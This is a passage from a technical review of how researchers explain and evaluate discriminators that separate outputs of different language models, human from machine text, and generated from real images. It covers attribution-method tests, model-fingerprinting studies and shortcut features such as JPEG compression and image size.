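| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Effect of named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The numbers are median ratings. Explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but people never rejected the faulty network without a warning. With a warning, they rejected it only when given TCAV, which requires the user to name in advance the concepts to test.

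*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown signals. The paper proposes a score that can compare all types of explanation in this setting.

### Explaining detectors of machine-generated text

A detector of machine-generated text resembles a classifier that tells two chat models apart, except that one of the two sources is human. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, tested three attribution methods on three such detectors, using 305 answers of 50 to 150 words, some written by people and some by ChatGPT. Two of the detectors were fine-tuned language encoders with accuracies of 99% and 92%. The third was DetectGPT, which needs no training on labelled examples. It reached 74% in a reduced version that needs less computation.

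The methods were SHAP, LIME and Anchor. SHAP gave every word a score, LIME showed only the ten most important words, and Anchor looked for a short rule, such as "if the text contains this word, the detector will predict 'machine' at least 75% of the time".

In the first test, the pointing game, Schoenegger and colleagues combined random sentences from human and machine answers into new texts. If the detector labelled one of these texts "machine", the word with the highest attribution should come from a machine-written sentence. For Anchor, they measured the share of words in its rule that came from the source that matched the detector's label.

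The second test masked the ten highest-ranked words, or the words in Anchor's rule, and measured how much the detector's accuracy fell on texts it had originally classified correctly.

They tested stability in three ways. First, they ran each method five times on the same text. Second, they replaced one word with new text from a language model, kept only the edits that left the detector's verdict unchanged, and compared the remaining words' attributions before and after the edit. Third, they deleted the end of a text and had a language model write new endings until the verdict flipped. Since the new ending caused the flip, it should get a higher average attribution than the unchanged beginning.

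The table shows results averaged over the three detectors. Agreement is 1 when attributions match perfectly and 0 when they match as often as they would by chance.

| Test | SHAP | LIME | Anchor | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, share correct | 0.692 | 0.546 | 0.589 | 0.565 |
| Accuracy lost by masking, in points | 50.4 | 46.9 | 28.3 | 51.2 |
| Agreement between repeated runs | 0.695 | 0.136 | 0.160 | −0.167 |
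| Agreement after a small edit | 0.596 | 0.394 | 0.210 | −0.139 |
| New ending ranked above the beginning | 0.774 | 0.587 | 0.289 | 0.498 |

On average, SHAP was the best method in the pointing game, and LIME did no better than random scores. SHAP's accuracy varied widely between detectors, from 81% for the most accurate detector to 64% for DetectGPT, where random scores were right 58% of the time. The game assumes that a detector bases its classification on sentences from the matching source, which is less likely to be true of a detector that is often wrong. A word from the right sentence also earns a point even if another word in that sentence mattered more.

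In the masking test, masking ten random words reduced the detectors' performance as much as masking the ten words that SHAP ranked highest. The detectors may have reacted to the masks themselves, since missing words could be a real clue to who wrote a text. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge this general problem. They also point out that SHAP averages a word's effect over many combinations of words, so its ten highest-ranked words need not be the ten whose joint removal reduces performance most. Either way, this test gives no evidence that the methods found the words the detectors depended on.

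SHAP was more stable than LIME in repeated runs because the version that Schoenegger and colleagues used involves no random sampling, while LIME draws new random copies of the text for each run. SHAP therefore gives identical results each time for the two fine-tuned detectors. It was also ahead in the other stability tests, which are more informative. But for DetectGPT, which is itself random, SHAP's agreement after a small edit was only 0.08.

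### What readers found useful and what they could predict

Schoenegger and colleagues also tested whether the explanations helped people understand the detectors. They recruited 36 students with a background in computer science, most of whom had never used an explanation method. Each student worked with one detector and one method. The students first saw the detector's verdicts on one set of texts and tried to predict its verdicts, whether correct or not, on a second set. They then saw the first set again with explanations and predicted the detector's verdicts on the second set again.

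The students also rated on a scale from 1 to 5 whether each explanation would help them predict the detector, with 3 as neutral.

| Method | Accuracy before explanations | Accuracy after | Rated helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.31 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 2.84 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.51 |

Students gave LIME the highest rating, and also rated it highest for helping them understand individual verdicts and how the detector works in general. But students who saw LIME's explanations became significantly worse at predicting the detector's verdicts (p = 0.006). The small gains with SHAP and Anchor were not statistically significant. Students' sense that they understood the detector was therefore a poor guide to whether they did.

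LIME may have been rated better than SHAP because its list of ten words was easier to read than SHAP's score for every word. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. The study was small, with about 12 students per method. LIME's accuracy fell for all three detectors, but no single fall was significant. No group repeated the task without explanations, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the size of any one change.

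Schoenegger and colleagues gave the explanations a good chance to help by pairing texts with similar explanations, rather than choosing texts at random, so that students could apply what they learned from one text to the other. They advise against showing these explanations to untrained users, but see some value in them for exploring a model or dataset, and recommend SHAP for that purpose. The study did not test whether students had learned how human and machine text differ, which is what someone comparing two sources would want to know.

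### Many small, correlated differences

Planted differences are much simpler than the differences between real chat models. An invented word never occurs in the original texts, and it determines the label alone or with one other word. In real outputs, phrases often occur together, and equally accurate discriminators can rely on different phrases, so there is no single correct ranking to compare an attribution against.

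Real differences between models also may not consist of particular words. Bastings and colleagues tested only planted words, partly because they doubted that a person could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlights. Schoenegger and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their user study. The sentiment of a film review depends on obvious words, but a detector may use small shifts in word frequency or sentence construction.

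Many small differences can together make a discriminator accurate. Suppose that 1,000 phrases each appear independently in 10% of one model's answers and 12% of the other's. A discriminator that used one phrase would be right 51% of the time, while an ideal one that used all 1,000 would be right about 84% of the time. The phrases would all be equally important, so a list of the top ten would contain only real differences but leave out 99% of the evidence.

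## What discriminators found in the outputs of language models

Real chat models differ in many ways at once, and discriminators can usually tell them apart. Researchers have published lists of phrases and formatting habits that distinguish each model. Most of these lists come from a simpler classifier than the highly accurate discriminator, or from no classifier, so they don't explain how that discriminator tells the models apart.

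### How well discriminators separate models

The 99.3% accuracy for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from a comparison in which Sun and colleagues also tested Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected the answers between November 2024 and February 2025, and developers have since replaced all five models. They took the prompts from UltraChat, a dataset of mostly synthetic conversations, and sampled each model with its default settings.

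The discriminator was LLM2vec, a language model that turns text into embeddings, plus a final layer that scores each candidate model. It was trained on the first 512 tokens of 10,000 answers per model and tested on another 1,000 per model. It correctly identified which of the five models wrote an answer 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and its accuracy on pairs of models ranged from 97.2% to 99.9%. Older encoders did somewhat worse, with BERT reaching 91.1% when choosing among all five.

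Models from the same family were harder to separate. A discriminator choosing among four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Instruction training made a bigger difference than size. A discriminator was right 96.8% of the time when telling the instruction-trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen from its base version, which has only learned to continue text.

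These results did not depend much on the choice of prompts. In tests on four smaller models, a discriminator trained on answers to one set of prompts was 88% to 99% accurate on answers to three other sets. Sampling settings are also unlikely to explain the results. When a Llama model generated answers with two sampling methods, a discriminator identified the method with at most 59.6% accuracy.

Newer models are also easy to separate, even on a much narrower task. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large each analyse 55 political statements five times, with the same instructions. A fifth class, "unknown", contained analyses by a Qwen and a Llama model. Dietrich trained T5, a small language model, to name the source and tested it on analyses of 24 new statements. The average F1 score was 0.978 out of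 a possible 1. F1 combines the share of each model's texts that the discriminator finds with how often it is right when it names that model.

Dietrich also measured how much shared prompts inflate such scores. With about 220 training texts, F1 was 0.94 when analyses of the same statement could appear in both the training and held-out data, and 0.87 when they could not. With about 880 training texts, the scores were 0.996 and 0.991, so the overlap mattered mainly when training data was scarce.

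Accuracy is lower when the task fixes most of the text in advance. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) asked models to polish 2,000 abstracts of scientific papers from 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Discriminators similar to those of Sun and colleagues identified which of two models had polished an abstract about 80% to 90% of the time, and which of four about 60% of the time. These figures are somewhat too high, because for each comparison Geng and colleagues reported the result from the training settings that did best on the test set.

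Geng and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of four developers. With BERT as the discriminator and the longer of two prompts, accuracy was lower for the newer models in five of seven comparisons. They suggest that models may be becoming more alike. But they also found that the newer models tended to keep more of the original wording, which gives a discriminator less evidence to use even if the models' own styles are as different as before.

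### Removing features and retraining the discriminator

Sun and colleagues changed the answers and trained a new discriminator on each changed version, rather than applying SHAP or a saliency map to their neural network. The table shows accuracy for the five chat models, for four smaller instruction-following models (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral), and for the base versions of those four.

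| What the discriminator received | Chat | Instruction-following | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| New answers of at most 100 words | – | 93.0% | – |
| New answers in plain text | – | 91.4% | – |
| Special characters removed | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| Words also shuffled | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Letters shuffled instead | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Markdown elements only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
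| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% | 25% |

They got the new answers by adding an instruction about length or format to the prompts. The discriminator's high accuracy on these answers shows that it doesn't need large differences in length or formatting, at least for the smaller models. They didn't report accuracy for the chat models under these instructions.

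The chat models differ a lot in formatting. Sun and colleagues kept only markdown elements, such as headings, bold text and bullet points, and replaced everything else with "xxx". A discriminator that received only this text was still 73.1% accurate. Yet removing special characters, which include punctuation and markdown symbols, lowered accuracy on the chat models by only 2 points, because a discriminator that can't see the formatting can get nearly the same accuracy from the words. The accuracy lost by removing a feature therefore measures only what the remaining features can't make up for.

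For the base models, removing special characters lowered the classifier's accuracy by 12 points, even though markdown alone gave an accuracy of only 38.5%. Base models write mostly plain text, so ordinary punctuation and spacing probably account for much of this drop.

Discriminators can still tell the models apart when the words are shuffled, so they don't need whole phrases or sentence structure. For example, a discriminator can recognise many of Claude's answers by the word "according", even when shuffling separates it from "to the text". Word order does help, though, since shuffling raised the error rate on the chat models from 4.9% to 11.1%.

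Shuffling the letters reduced accuracy to 39.1%, so letter frequencies can't explain the original result. This is still almost twice the accuracy expected from guessing, although Sun and colleagues describe it as approaching chance and conclude that letters contribute minimally. Scrambled text can still reveal how long an answer was, which may partly explain why accuracy stayed above chance. The 39.1% figure may also understate how much the letters reveal, since LLM2vec was trained on ordinary text and may handle scrambled text badly.

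For the last three changes, GPT-4o mini rewrote the answers. Accuracy on the chat models stayed above 91% after either paraphrasing or translation, so the classifier didn't need the original wording. Sun and colleagues infer that meaning plays a larger role than exact word choice, but their test doesn't establish this. They told GPT-4o mini to preserve the meaning and said nothing about format, so a paraphrase or translation could keep the headings, lists, approximate length and order of points.

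Summarizing each answer in one paragraph removed most of that structure and lowered accuracy to 58.1%. This is still nearly three times the rate for guessing, and the best evidence in the table that the models' answers differ in content as well as style.

Several kinds of feature can each identify the chat models fairly well on their own, and few are necessary. A discriminator given only the first token of each answer still reached about 50% accuracy. One that receives complete answers could rely on almost any mixture of these features and do equally well, so retraining can't show which mixture the original discriminator used.

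### Which discriminator the phrases describe

The phrases that Sun and colleagues reported, such as "certainly" for GPT-4o and "based on" for Claude, come from a logistic regression. This linear classifier has a separate set of coefficients for each model and predicts the model with the highest score. The weighted count of word or word pair j in an answer, called its TF-IDF value, is roughly

xⱼ = (occurrences of j in the answer) × log(N/nⱼ),

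where N is the number of answers and nⱼ is the number that contain j. A word that appears in few answers therefore gets more weight per occurrence than a common one. Sun and colleagues ranked the words by their coefficients for each model, left out common words that the models shared, and listed the top ten.

A large coefficient for "certainly" means that the word raises GPT-4o's score, but how well the word separates GPT-4o from Claude depends on the difference between its coefficients for the two models.

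This classifier was right 85.5% of the time, making about 725 mistakes on 5,000 test answers, compared with about 145 for the neural network. Its input included no formatting and no word order beyond pairs of words, so its coefficients can't show how the network correctly classified most of the answers this classifier got wrong.

Sun and colleagues checked some differences by plotting the most common first words of each model's answers, the frequencies of the 20 most common words, and the number of markdown elements per answer. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other chat models, and many of its answers had no bold text or headings. Anyone can verify these differences in overall frequency without a classifier. But they gave no such counts for phrases like "according to", so they confirmed the formatting habits more thoroughly than the phrases.

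They also asked a language model to compare 35 pairs of answers and summarise the differences. It described GPT-4o's answers as detailed and heavily formatted, and Claude's as concise and plain. They repeated this with three other models as judges and got similar descriptions, but did not test whether anyone could use these descriptions to identify the source of new answers.

The gap in accuracy between the most accurate discriminator and the readable one can be much wider. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) compared six public base models with about 7 billion parameters each, including Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon. Each model continued the first 50 characters of web pages. A neural discriminator trained on a million texts per model picked the right model 85.0% of the time. A logistic regression on counts of words and word pieces was right 49.2% of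 the time, and guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

The features Suzuki and colleagues listed come from the logistic regression. For Mistral, they include "##", which marks a heading in markdown. For Sarashina2, a model from Japan, they include "XXXX", which often stands in for a phone number or email address. Suzuki and colleagues think such features reflect how developers cleaned their training data. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not check the training data for these features or report how often each model produced them.

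### Why the outputs are separable at all

Public models differ in training data, size and much else, so comparing them can't show which difference makes their outputs separable. Suzuki and colleagues therefore trained their own models on the same 100 billion tokens of web text and varied one thing at a time. Each row of the table gives the classifier's accuracy at telling three models apart, where guessing would give 33.3%. Except in the first row, all the models had 1 billion parameters.

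| What differed between the three models | Word counts | Neural discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Size (0.5, 1 or 3 billion parameters) | 39.0% | 55.6% |
| Learning rate | 39.4% | 49.4% |
| Weight decay | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Random seed | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Initial weights only | 38.0% | 39.9% |

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's weights, and weight decay pulls the weights towards zero. The random seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training data. All the accuracies are further above chance than sampling error can explain. With 10,000 test texts, the standard deviation from guessing is about 0.5 points, and the lowest accuracy in the table is more than nine standard deviations above 33.3%.

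When the models differed only in their random seed, the neural discriminator was hardly more accurate than a classifier using word counts. This suggests that the differences were mostly small shifts in word frequency. Most of these shifts seem to come from the order of the training data, because changing the order alone gave about the same word-count accuracy as changing both the order and the initial weights. Suzuki and colleagues did not report which words shifted.

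When some of these models were trained ten times longer, on a trillion tokens, their outputs became harder to separate as training went on. But after copies of one model were briefly fine-tuned on the same instructions in different orders, a classifier could tell their outputs apart with about 40% accuracy.

Suppose a developer retrains a model without certain documents to study their effect, and a discriminator can tell the new model from the old one. Removing the documents may have had no effect, because a new seed alone could have made the models just as easy to tell apart. The developer would need to compare the discriminator's accuracy with that of one trained on the outputs of two models that differ only in their seed. Any phrases that an attribution method identifies need the same comparison.

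Training data still has a much larger effect than the seed. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A discriminator's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They then fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen base model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's. A discriminator could tell these copies apart 98.9% of the time.

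A model can therefore pick up another model's habits from that model's outputs. To look for such similarities, Sun and colleagues trained the discriminator without one model's answers, then recorded which of the other models it assigned those answers to. It assigned 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. This doesn't show that xAI trained Grok on ChatGPT's answers, since the discriminator had to assign each answer to one of the models it was trained on.

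### Features named for newer models

A list of phrases can go out of date quickly. Geng and colleagues found that newer models have largely stopped using "delve" and "intricate", which people had come to associate with ChatGPT. In their experiment, most models used "the" and "of" less often than the original abstracts did. Every model except GPT-5 nano strongly favoured "furthermore".

Geng and colleagues drew these findings from word counts in the original and polished abstracts rather than from their discriminators, so each finding is a marginal difference by construction. They chose word counts partly because the discriminators were hard to interpret and often mistook human writing for a model's.

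They then looked for the same changes in real abstracts on arXiv, a large preprint server. For each word, they fitted a straight line to its frequency from 2015 to 2021 and extended the line to 2026. "The" and "of" have fallen clearly below their trend lines. "Furthermore" rose sharply and has recently returned close to its earlier trend, which would fit a shift towards models like GPT-5 nano. These changes are useful evidence that the word preferences appear outside the experiment. They don't show that the discriminators relied on those words, and writing habits may also have changed for other reasons.

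In earlier work, Dietrich had noticed the phrase "not verifiable as stated" recurring in GPT-5.2's political analyses by reading them, not by using a discriminator. The later study describes the phrase as part of a broader stylistic pattern that T5 can learn, but Dietrich did not apply an attribution method to T5 or retrain it with the phrase removed. The phrase may therefore be a real habit of GPT-5.2 without being the reason for T5's success.

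T5's high score on new statements shows that it had learned more than the content of the old ones. Dietrich concludes that it learned genuine patterns of style, but a consistent layout or a stock phrase would carry over to new statements too. Average word overlap gives little indication of what T5 used. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity in weighted word counts was 0.10 between two analyses of different statements by the same model and 0.08 between analyses by different models.

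Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, applied SHAP to a discriminator's word features. For each of 100 people, they gave six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, three product reviews by that person and asked for a new review in the same style. They then trained random forests to decide whether a review came from a person or from one of the six models, keeping all reviews linked to the same person on one side of the train-test split.

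The random forest was right 86.7% of the time with counts of words and word pairs. A version that used embeddings from a neural network built to recognise authors was right 86.5% of the time, so using the readable features did not lower accuracy here. The SHAP values describe the same discriminator that reached the reported accuracy, which avoids the mismatch in the work of Sun and colleagues.

The features with the highest SHAP importance were mostly very common words and contractions, such as "I've", "it's", "The" and "don't". "Compared" ranked first for Grok 4.1 Fast, and "great" ranked second for human reviews. These importance scores have no sign, so they don't show whether people used "great" more or less often than the models did.

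Gupta and Ishihara call this analysis preliminary. They give no word frequencies alongside the SHAP scores, and they don't test whether accuracy falls when the listed words are removed. Rudnicka counted contractions directly for other prompts and found very different rates among models from 2026, so it is plausible that contraction rates really differ here too.

But six contractions, including "I've" and "don't", appear twice among the top 20 features for word counts. Gupta and Ishihara removed all punctuation except apostrophes, so the duplicates may be versions with straight and curly apostrophes, which a computer treats as different words. If so, some of the importance comes from which apostrophe a source uses, not from the contractions themselves. Counting how often each source uses each version would settle the question.

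The most striking difference in their study came from comparing sentences directly, without SHAP. They checked each new review for sentences that also appeared in the three reviews the model had received. With the simpler prompt, Gemini 3 Pro copied 743 sentences exactly, while no other model copied more than 38. Comparing reviews by the same person gave only 58 exact matches. Gemini was also the hardest source to identify, and the random forest most often mistook its reviews for human ones. Copying probably explains part of this, but a ranking of single words and word pairs can't show that whole sentences were copied.

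### SHAP values for embedding dimensions

SHAP can only explain a discriminator in terms of the features it receives. Mohammed Ali and Yousif (2025), in *Interpretable Multi-Label Classification of Human- and Large Language Model-Generated Texts*, trained a classifier to sort texts into 18 classes, one for human writing and 17 for families of language models. They used an existing neural network to turn each text into an embedding and gave its numbers to XGBoost, a classifier built from decision trees. The best version was 89% accurate.

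This accuracy may be too high because Mohammed Ali and Yousif balanced the classes by duplicating random texts from the smaller ones before splitting the data. Copies of the same text could therefore end up in both the training set and the test set, and XGBoost could classify the test copy correctly without having learned anything about the model's style.

The SHAP values explain an XGBoost classifier trained on text embeddings, so they attribute each prediction to dimensions of the embedding. A typical result would be that dimension 212 contributed strongly to the prediction "Claude". That may be correct, but nobody knows what dimension 212 measures, and it need not correspond to any single property of a text. Rotating the whole embedding space would preserve the distances and angles between texts, so the embeddings would contain the same information, but each new dimension would be a mixture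 of the old ones. SHAP values for a classifier trained on the rotated embeddings would then refer to a different set of features, which would be just as impossible to interpret.

Mohammed Ali and Yousif describe the SHAP results as semantically meaningful, although their SHAP values belong to dimensions rather than words. They also ran LIME on the words of individual texts and report that it often highlighted words with high SHAP contributions. But no word has a SHAP value to compare with its LIME weight, and they report no measure of agreement between the two methods. They did not test the words LIME highlighted by counting them or by removing them and retraining.

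SHAP could produce readable attributions for the same classifier if the analyst treated the embedding network and XGBoost as one function from words to predictions. This would take much more computation than applying SHAP to XGBoost alone, because every altered text would need a new embedding, but it would at least identify words that the analyst could then count in each model's outputs.

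## Shortcut features: when the discriminator succeeds for an unwanted reason

Suppose a researcher collects answers from two chat models but limits one to 500 tokens and the other to 1,000. Many of the first model's answers will stop mid-sentence, and a discriminator can recognise them by the missing full stop. An attribution method that highlights the last word will describe the discriminator correctly, but the researcher will learn nothing about how the models write. A feature like this is called a shortcut because it separates the two samples well but isn't the kind of difference the researcher was looking for.

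### Shortcuts from collection and shortcuts from the models

Some shortcuts come from how the researcher collected the outputs, not from the models. Token limits are one source. System prompts, the hidden instructions that a chat service puts before the user's message, are another. If only one model is told to be brief, the discriminator will learn to associate brevity with that model. Chat software also wraps each message in a template, which can leave a stray marker or space in one model's answers. Images can differ in file format.

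Researchers can prevent such shortcuts if they anticipate them. For a test of AI-text detectors, Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026), in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, cut each news article at the first sentence ending after 150 words, so that detectors couldn't use missing punctuation as a clue. Sometimes the dataset makes prevention difficult. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *NOTAI.AI*, used a benchmark that contains altered versions of AI-written texts but not of human ones. Their detector classified 95.4% of the altered texts correctly, but they warn that it may have done so partly by recognising traces of the alteration.

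Other shortcuts are real but trivial differences between the models, such as length or the use of markdown. These can keep a discriminator from learning anything subtler. Collecting the outputs again under identical conditions would not remove them, though it would remove a shortcut caused by a token limit. The same feature can belong to either kind, since one model's answers may be shorter because of the model itself or because of its system prompt.

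### Why training settles for the easy feature

Discriminators usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the discriminator gives the correct model a low probability. For one training text, the derivative of this loss with respect to the logit is

p − y,

where p is the discriminator's probability that the second model wrote the text, and y is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. The text's effect on every weight in the network is proportional to this number.

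An untrained discriminator gives p = 0.5, so the derivative has a size of 0.5. Suppose the discriminator then learns that the second model uses headings and gives p = 0.98 to a text that has them. The derivative shrinks to 0.02. If the second model also tends to hedge its claims, this text now provides a training signal for hedging that is only 1/25 as strong as it was at the start.

Training therefore slows down but doesn't stop. If headings identify the model in every case, training will probably end before the discriminator learns about cautious wording, which wouldn't improve its accuracy. If 5% of the second model's answers have no headings, those answers still produce large corrections, and the discriminator can learn other features from them. This argument is based on the loss function, not on experiments, so it doesn't show how much a large language encoder would miss in practice.

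### Shortcuts depend on the question

Whether a feature is a shortcut arguably depends on the purpose of the comparison. The discriminator's task is to separate two samples, so any feature that does this on held-out outputs is a legitimate solution. A stray space at the start of each of one model's answers is a shortcut for someone comparing writing styles, but not for a customer checking for any change at all.

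Lopez-Paz and Oquab met this problem when they used their test to rank image generators. They trained many versions of a generative adversarial network to produce pictures of bedrooms or faces, varying the network's size and training it for between 1 and 200 passes through the data. They then tested how well new discriminators could tell each version's pictures from real photographs. On raw pixels, accuracy was near perfect for every version, however good or bad its pictures looked, because all the generated pictures contained a checkerboard-like pattern that was enough to identify them. The test correctly distinguished the pictures from photographs, but it couldn't rank the generators.

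Lopez-Paz and Oquab then passed every picture through ResNet-34, a network already trained to recognise objects in photographs, and gave the discriminator that network's features instead of pixels. With these features, the test gave different results for different generators. They believe the rankings are good enough for choosing between generators, though they admit that this is difficult to check objectively.

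The checkerboard pattern was a real property of the generators, so it resembles markdown more than a token limit. It was a nuisance only because Lopez-Paz and Oquab wanted to know how natural the pictures looked. People who build detectors of generated images want to find such patterns. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fake or JPEG?* that the layers that enlarge an image in this kind of generator leave grid-like traces, and that detectors using these traces have reached almost perfect accuracy.

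### File compression and image size

Detectors of generated images also use shortcuts. GenImage, a large dataset for training them, combines real photographs with pictures from eight generators. The photographs are JPEG files, which lose some detail through compression, and the generated pictures are lossless PNG files. Grommelt and colleagues list five other datasets with a similar mismatch.

They found that detectors trained on GenImage often mistook generated pictures for photographs after compression. The detectors might have treated compression as a sign of a real photograph, or compression might have destroyed the traces left by the generator. To test this, they took uncompressed photographs of faces, which contain no such traces, and compressed them by increasing amounts. A detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney recognised 80.5% of the photographs as real without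 compression, 94.8% with the lightest compression and 100% with the heaviest. Only the compression had changed, so the detector must have treated it as a sign of a real photograph. It had probably learned something else as well, since it was right about most of the uncompressed photographs.

Image size was another shortcut. Each generator produces pictures of one fixed size, while photographs vary. The detectors resize every image to 224 by 224 pixels, but resizing leaves traces that depend on the original size. Grommelt and colleagues found that detectors tended to make more mistakes on photographs close in size to the generated pictures they had trained on. For example, a detector trained on generated pictures of 128 by 128 pixels did well on most photographs but not on very small ones.

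Grommelt and colleagues then trained new detectors for three generators, using photographs and generated pictures with the same compression and similar sizes. They tested each detector on all eight generators. Average accuracy rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one type of network and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another, although the new training sets were less than a quarter as large. But accuracy fell by about 7 points when detectors trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion were tested on pictures from Wukong, a generator with the same output size. The earlier detectors' success on Wukong had probably depended partly on size.

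Later work has taken similar precautions. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports results separately for datasets with and without the JPEG mismatch. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) also tests its detector on pictures generated from descriptions of the real photographs, so that the real and generated pictures have similar content. This matters because, as Grommelt and colleagues point out, Stable Diffusion was trained on a different collection of photographs than the one in GenImage. A detector might learn to tell the two collections apart instead of telling generated pictures from real ones.

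### Telling image collections apart

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a neural network to identify which of three large collections of web images a picture came from. It was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Accuracy was above 62% for all 20 ways of choosing three collections out of six. As a control, they trained the network to tell apart several sets drawn at random from a single collection. It could then only memorise its training images, so its success with different collections reflects differences between them.

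Liu and He argue that the network learned something about what the pictures show, because its features also helped somewhat in recognising objects. But a network with only 7,000 parameters still reached 72.4%. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) note in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that 20 human experts in Liu and He's study averaged 45.4%. Together, these results suggest a simple cue that people don't notice. Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that the cue is image size, which differs between the collections and leaves traces after resizing.

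To test this, they generated meaningless textures and gave them to three classifiers trained on the real pictures. One collection, DataComp, contains many images of about 100 by 100 pixels, and the classifiers assigned 75% to 83% of the textures of that size to it. For textures of 640 by 640 pixels, a size more typical of the collection CC, they chose CC 49% to 57% of the time. They also changed what the classifier received and trained it again:

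| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pictures resized as usual | 84–87% |
| Pictures shrunk to half that size, then enlarged | 68–72% |
| Only the detail lost in resizing | 88–89% |
| DINOv2 features, linear classifier | 66.9% |
| DINOv2 features, grouped without labels | 47.0% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

The third row is weaker evidence than it looks. The detail an image loses in resizing includes object edges, so the classifier may still have received some information about what the picture showed. Shrinking the pictures also removes real detail along with the traces of resizing. The textures contain no objects, so they show more clearly that size can influence the classifier. But they are unlike anything it was trained on, so they don't show how much of its accuracy on real pictures depends on size.

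DINOv2 is a network trained without labels to give similar features to different versions of the same picture. Saleknia and Sabokrou sorted its features into three groups by similarity, without using the collection labels, and then matched the groups to the collections as well as possible. They conclude from the low accuracy of 47.0% that the collections differ little in content, but low accuracy doesn't show this. If two collections both contain people and landscapes, but in different proportions, the groups will separate people from landscapes and match neither collection. The linear classifier's 66.9% accuracy may partly come from such differences in content.

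The discriminator may also pick up on traces of resizing. Saleknia and Sabokrou used software to sharpen and enlarge pictures without changing what they showed. A linear classifier on DINOv2 features told the originals from the enlarged versions 76.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Lopez-Paz and Oquab had claimed that using a pretrained network's features ensures that only natural image statistics count. This result makes their claim doubtful, although they used a different network.

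Saleknia and Sabokrou compare the search for shortcuts to a game of Whac-a-Mole. Liu and He had already disrupted colour and added noise, and their network still did well. If researchers removed the traces of resizing, a classifier might use some other superficial cue, and its accuracy wouldn't show whether any such cues remained. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) instead transforms the pictures to isolate different types of information and identify what form the differences take. Repeatedly finding and removing shortcuts is still useful to someone who wants a list of differences, because each round can add one.

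### Detectors of AI-written text in new domains

Two 2026 studies applied SHAP to AI-text detectors that did badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained four types of classifier on each of two collections of human- and AI-written texts. PAN contains essays, news and fiction, and COLING has a wider mix that includes peer reviews and scientific papers. The classifiers used 30 measurements of each text, such as its number of paragraphs.

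The table gives F1 scores for AI-written texts. Slightly under two thirds of the texts in each test set are AI-written, so the last row adds the approximate score for labelling every text as AI-written.

| Classifier | PAN to PAN | PAN to COLING | COLING to COLING | COLING to PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.3 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 78.1 |
| XGBoost | 96.9 | 67.2 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
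| Random forest | 95.8 | 74.9 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| Logistic regression | 95.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 82.8 |
| Always "AI-written" | 78 | 77 | 77 | 78 |

Classifiers trained on PAN did very well on PAN, but none of them beat the last row on COLING. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that training on COLING may generalise better, because the classifiers trained on it scored about as well on PAN as on COLING. Comparison with the last row suggests another explanation, that these classifiers weren't very accurate on either dataset. In a test on 10,000 COLING texts, the random forest trained on COLING labelled 74% of the human texts as AI-written.

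For the classifier trained on PAN, the most important feature by SHAP was the variety of parts of speech. For the one trained on COLING, the top two were the number of paragraphs and how much the text shrinks when compressed. Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that the classifiers learned the peculiarities of each collection, since genuine signs of AI authorship would be equally important in both. But different importances alone don't show this, because equally accurate classifiers can rely on different features even when trained on the same data. The drop in performance is better evidence, but the classifiers trained on PAN must also have learned something that carries over to other collections. On a third collection, the best of them had an average F1 of 64.0, and combining all four raised it to 94.6.

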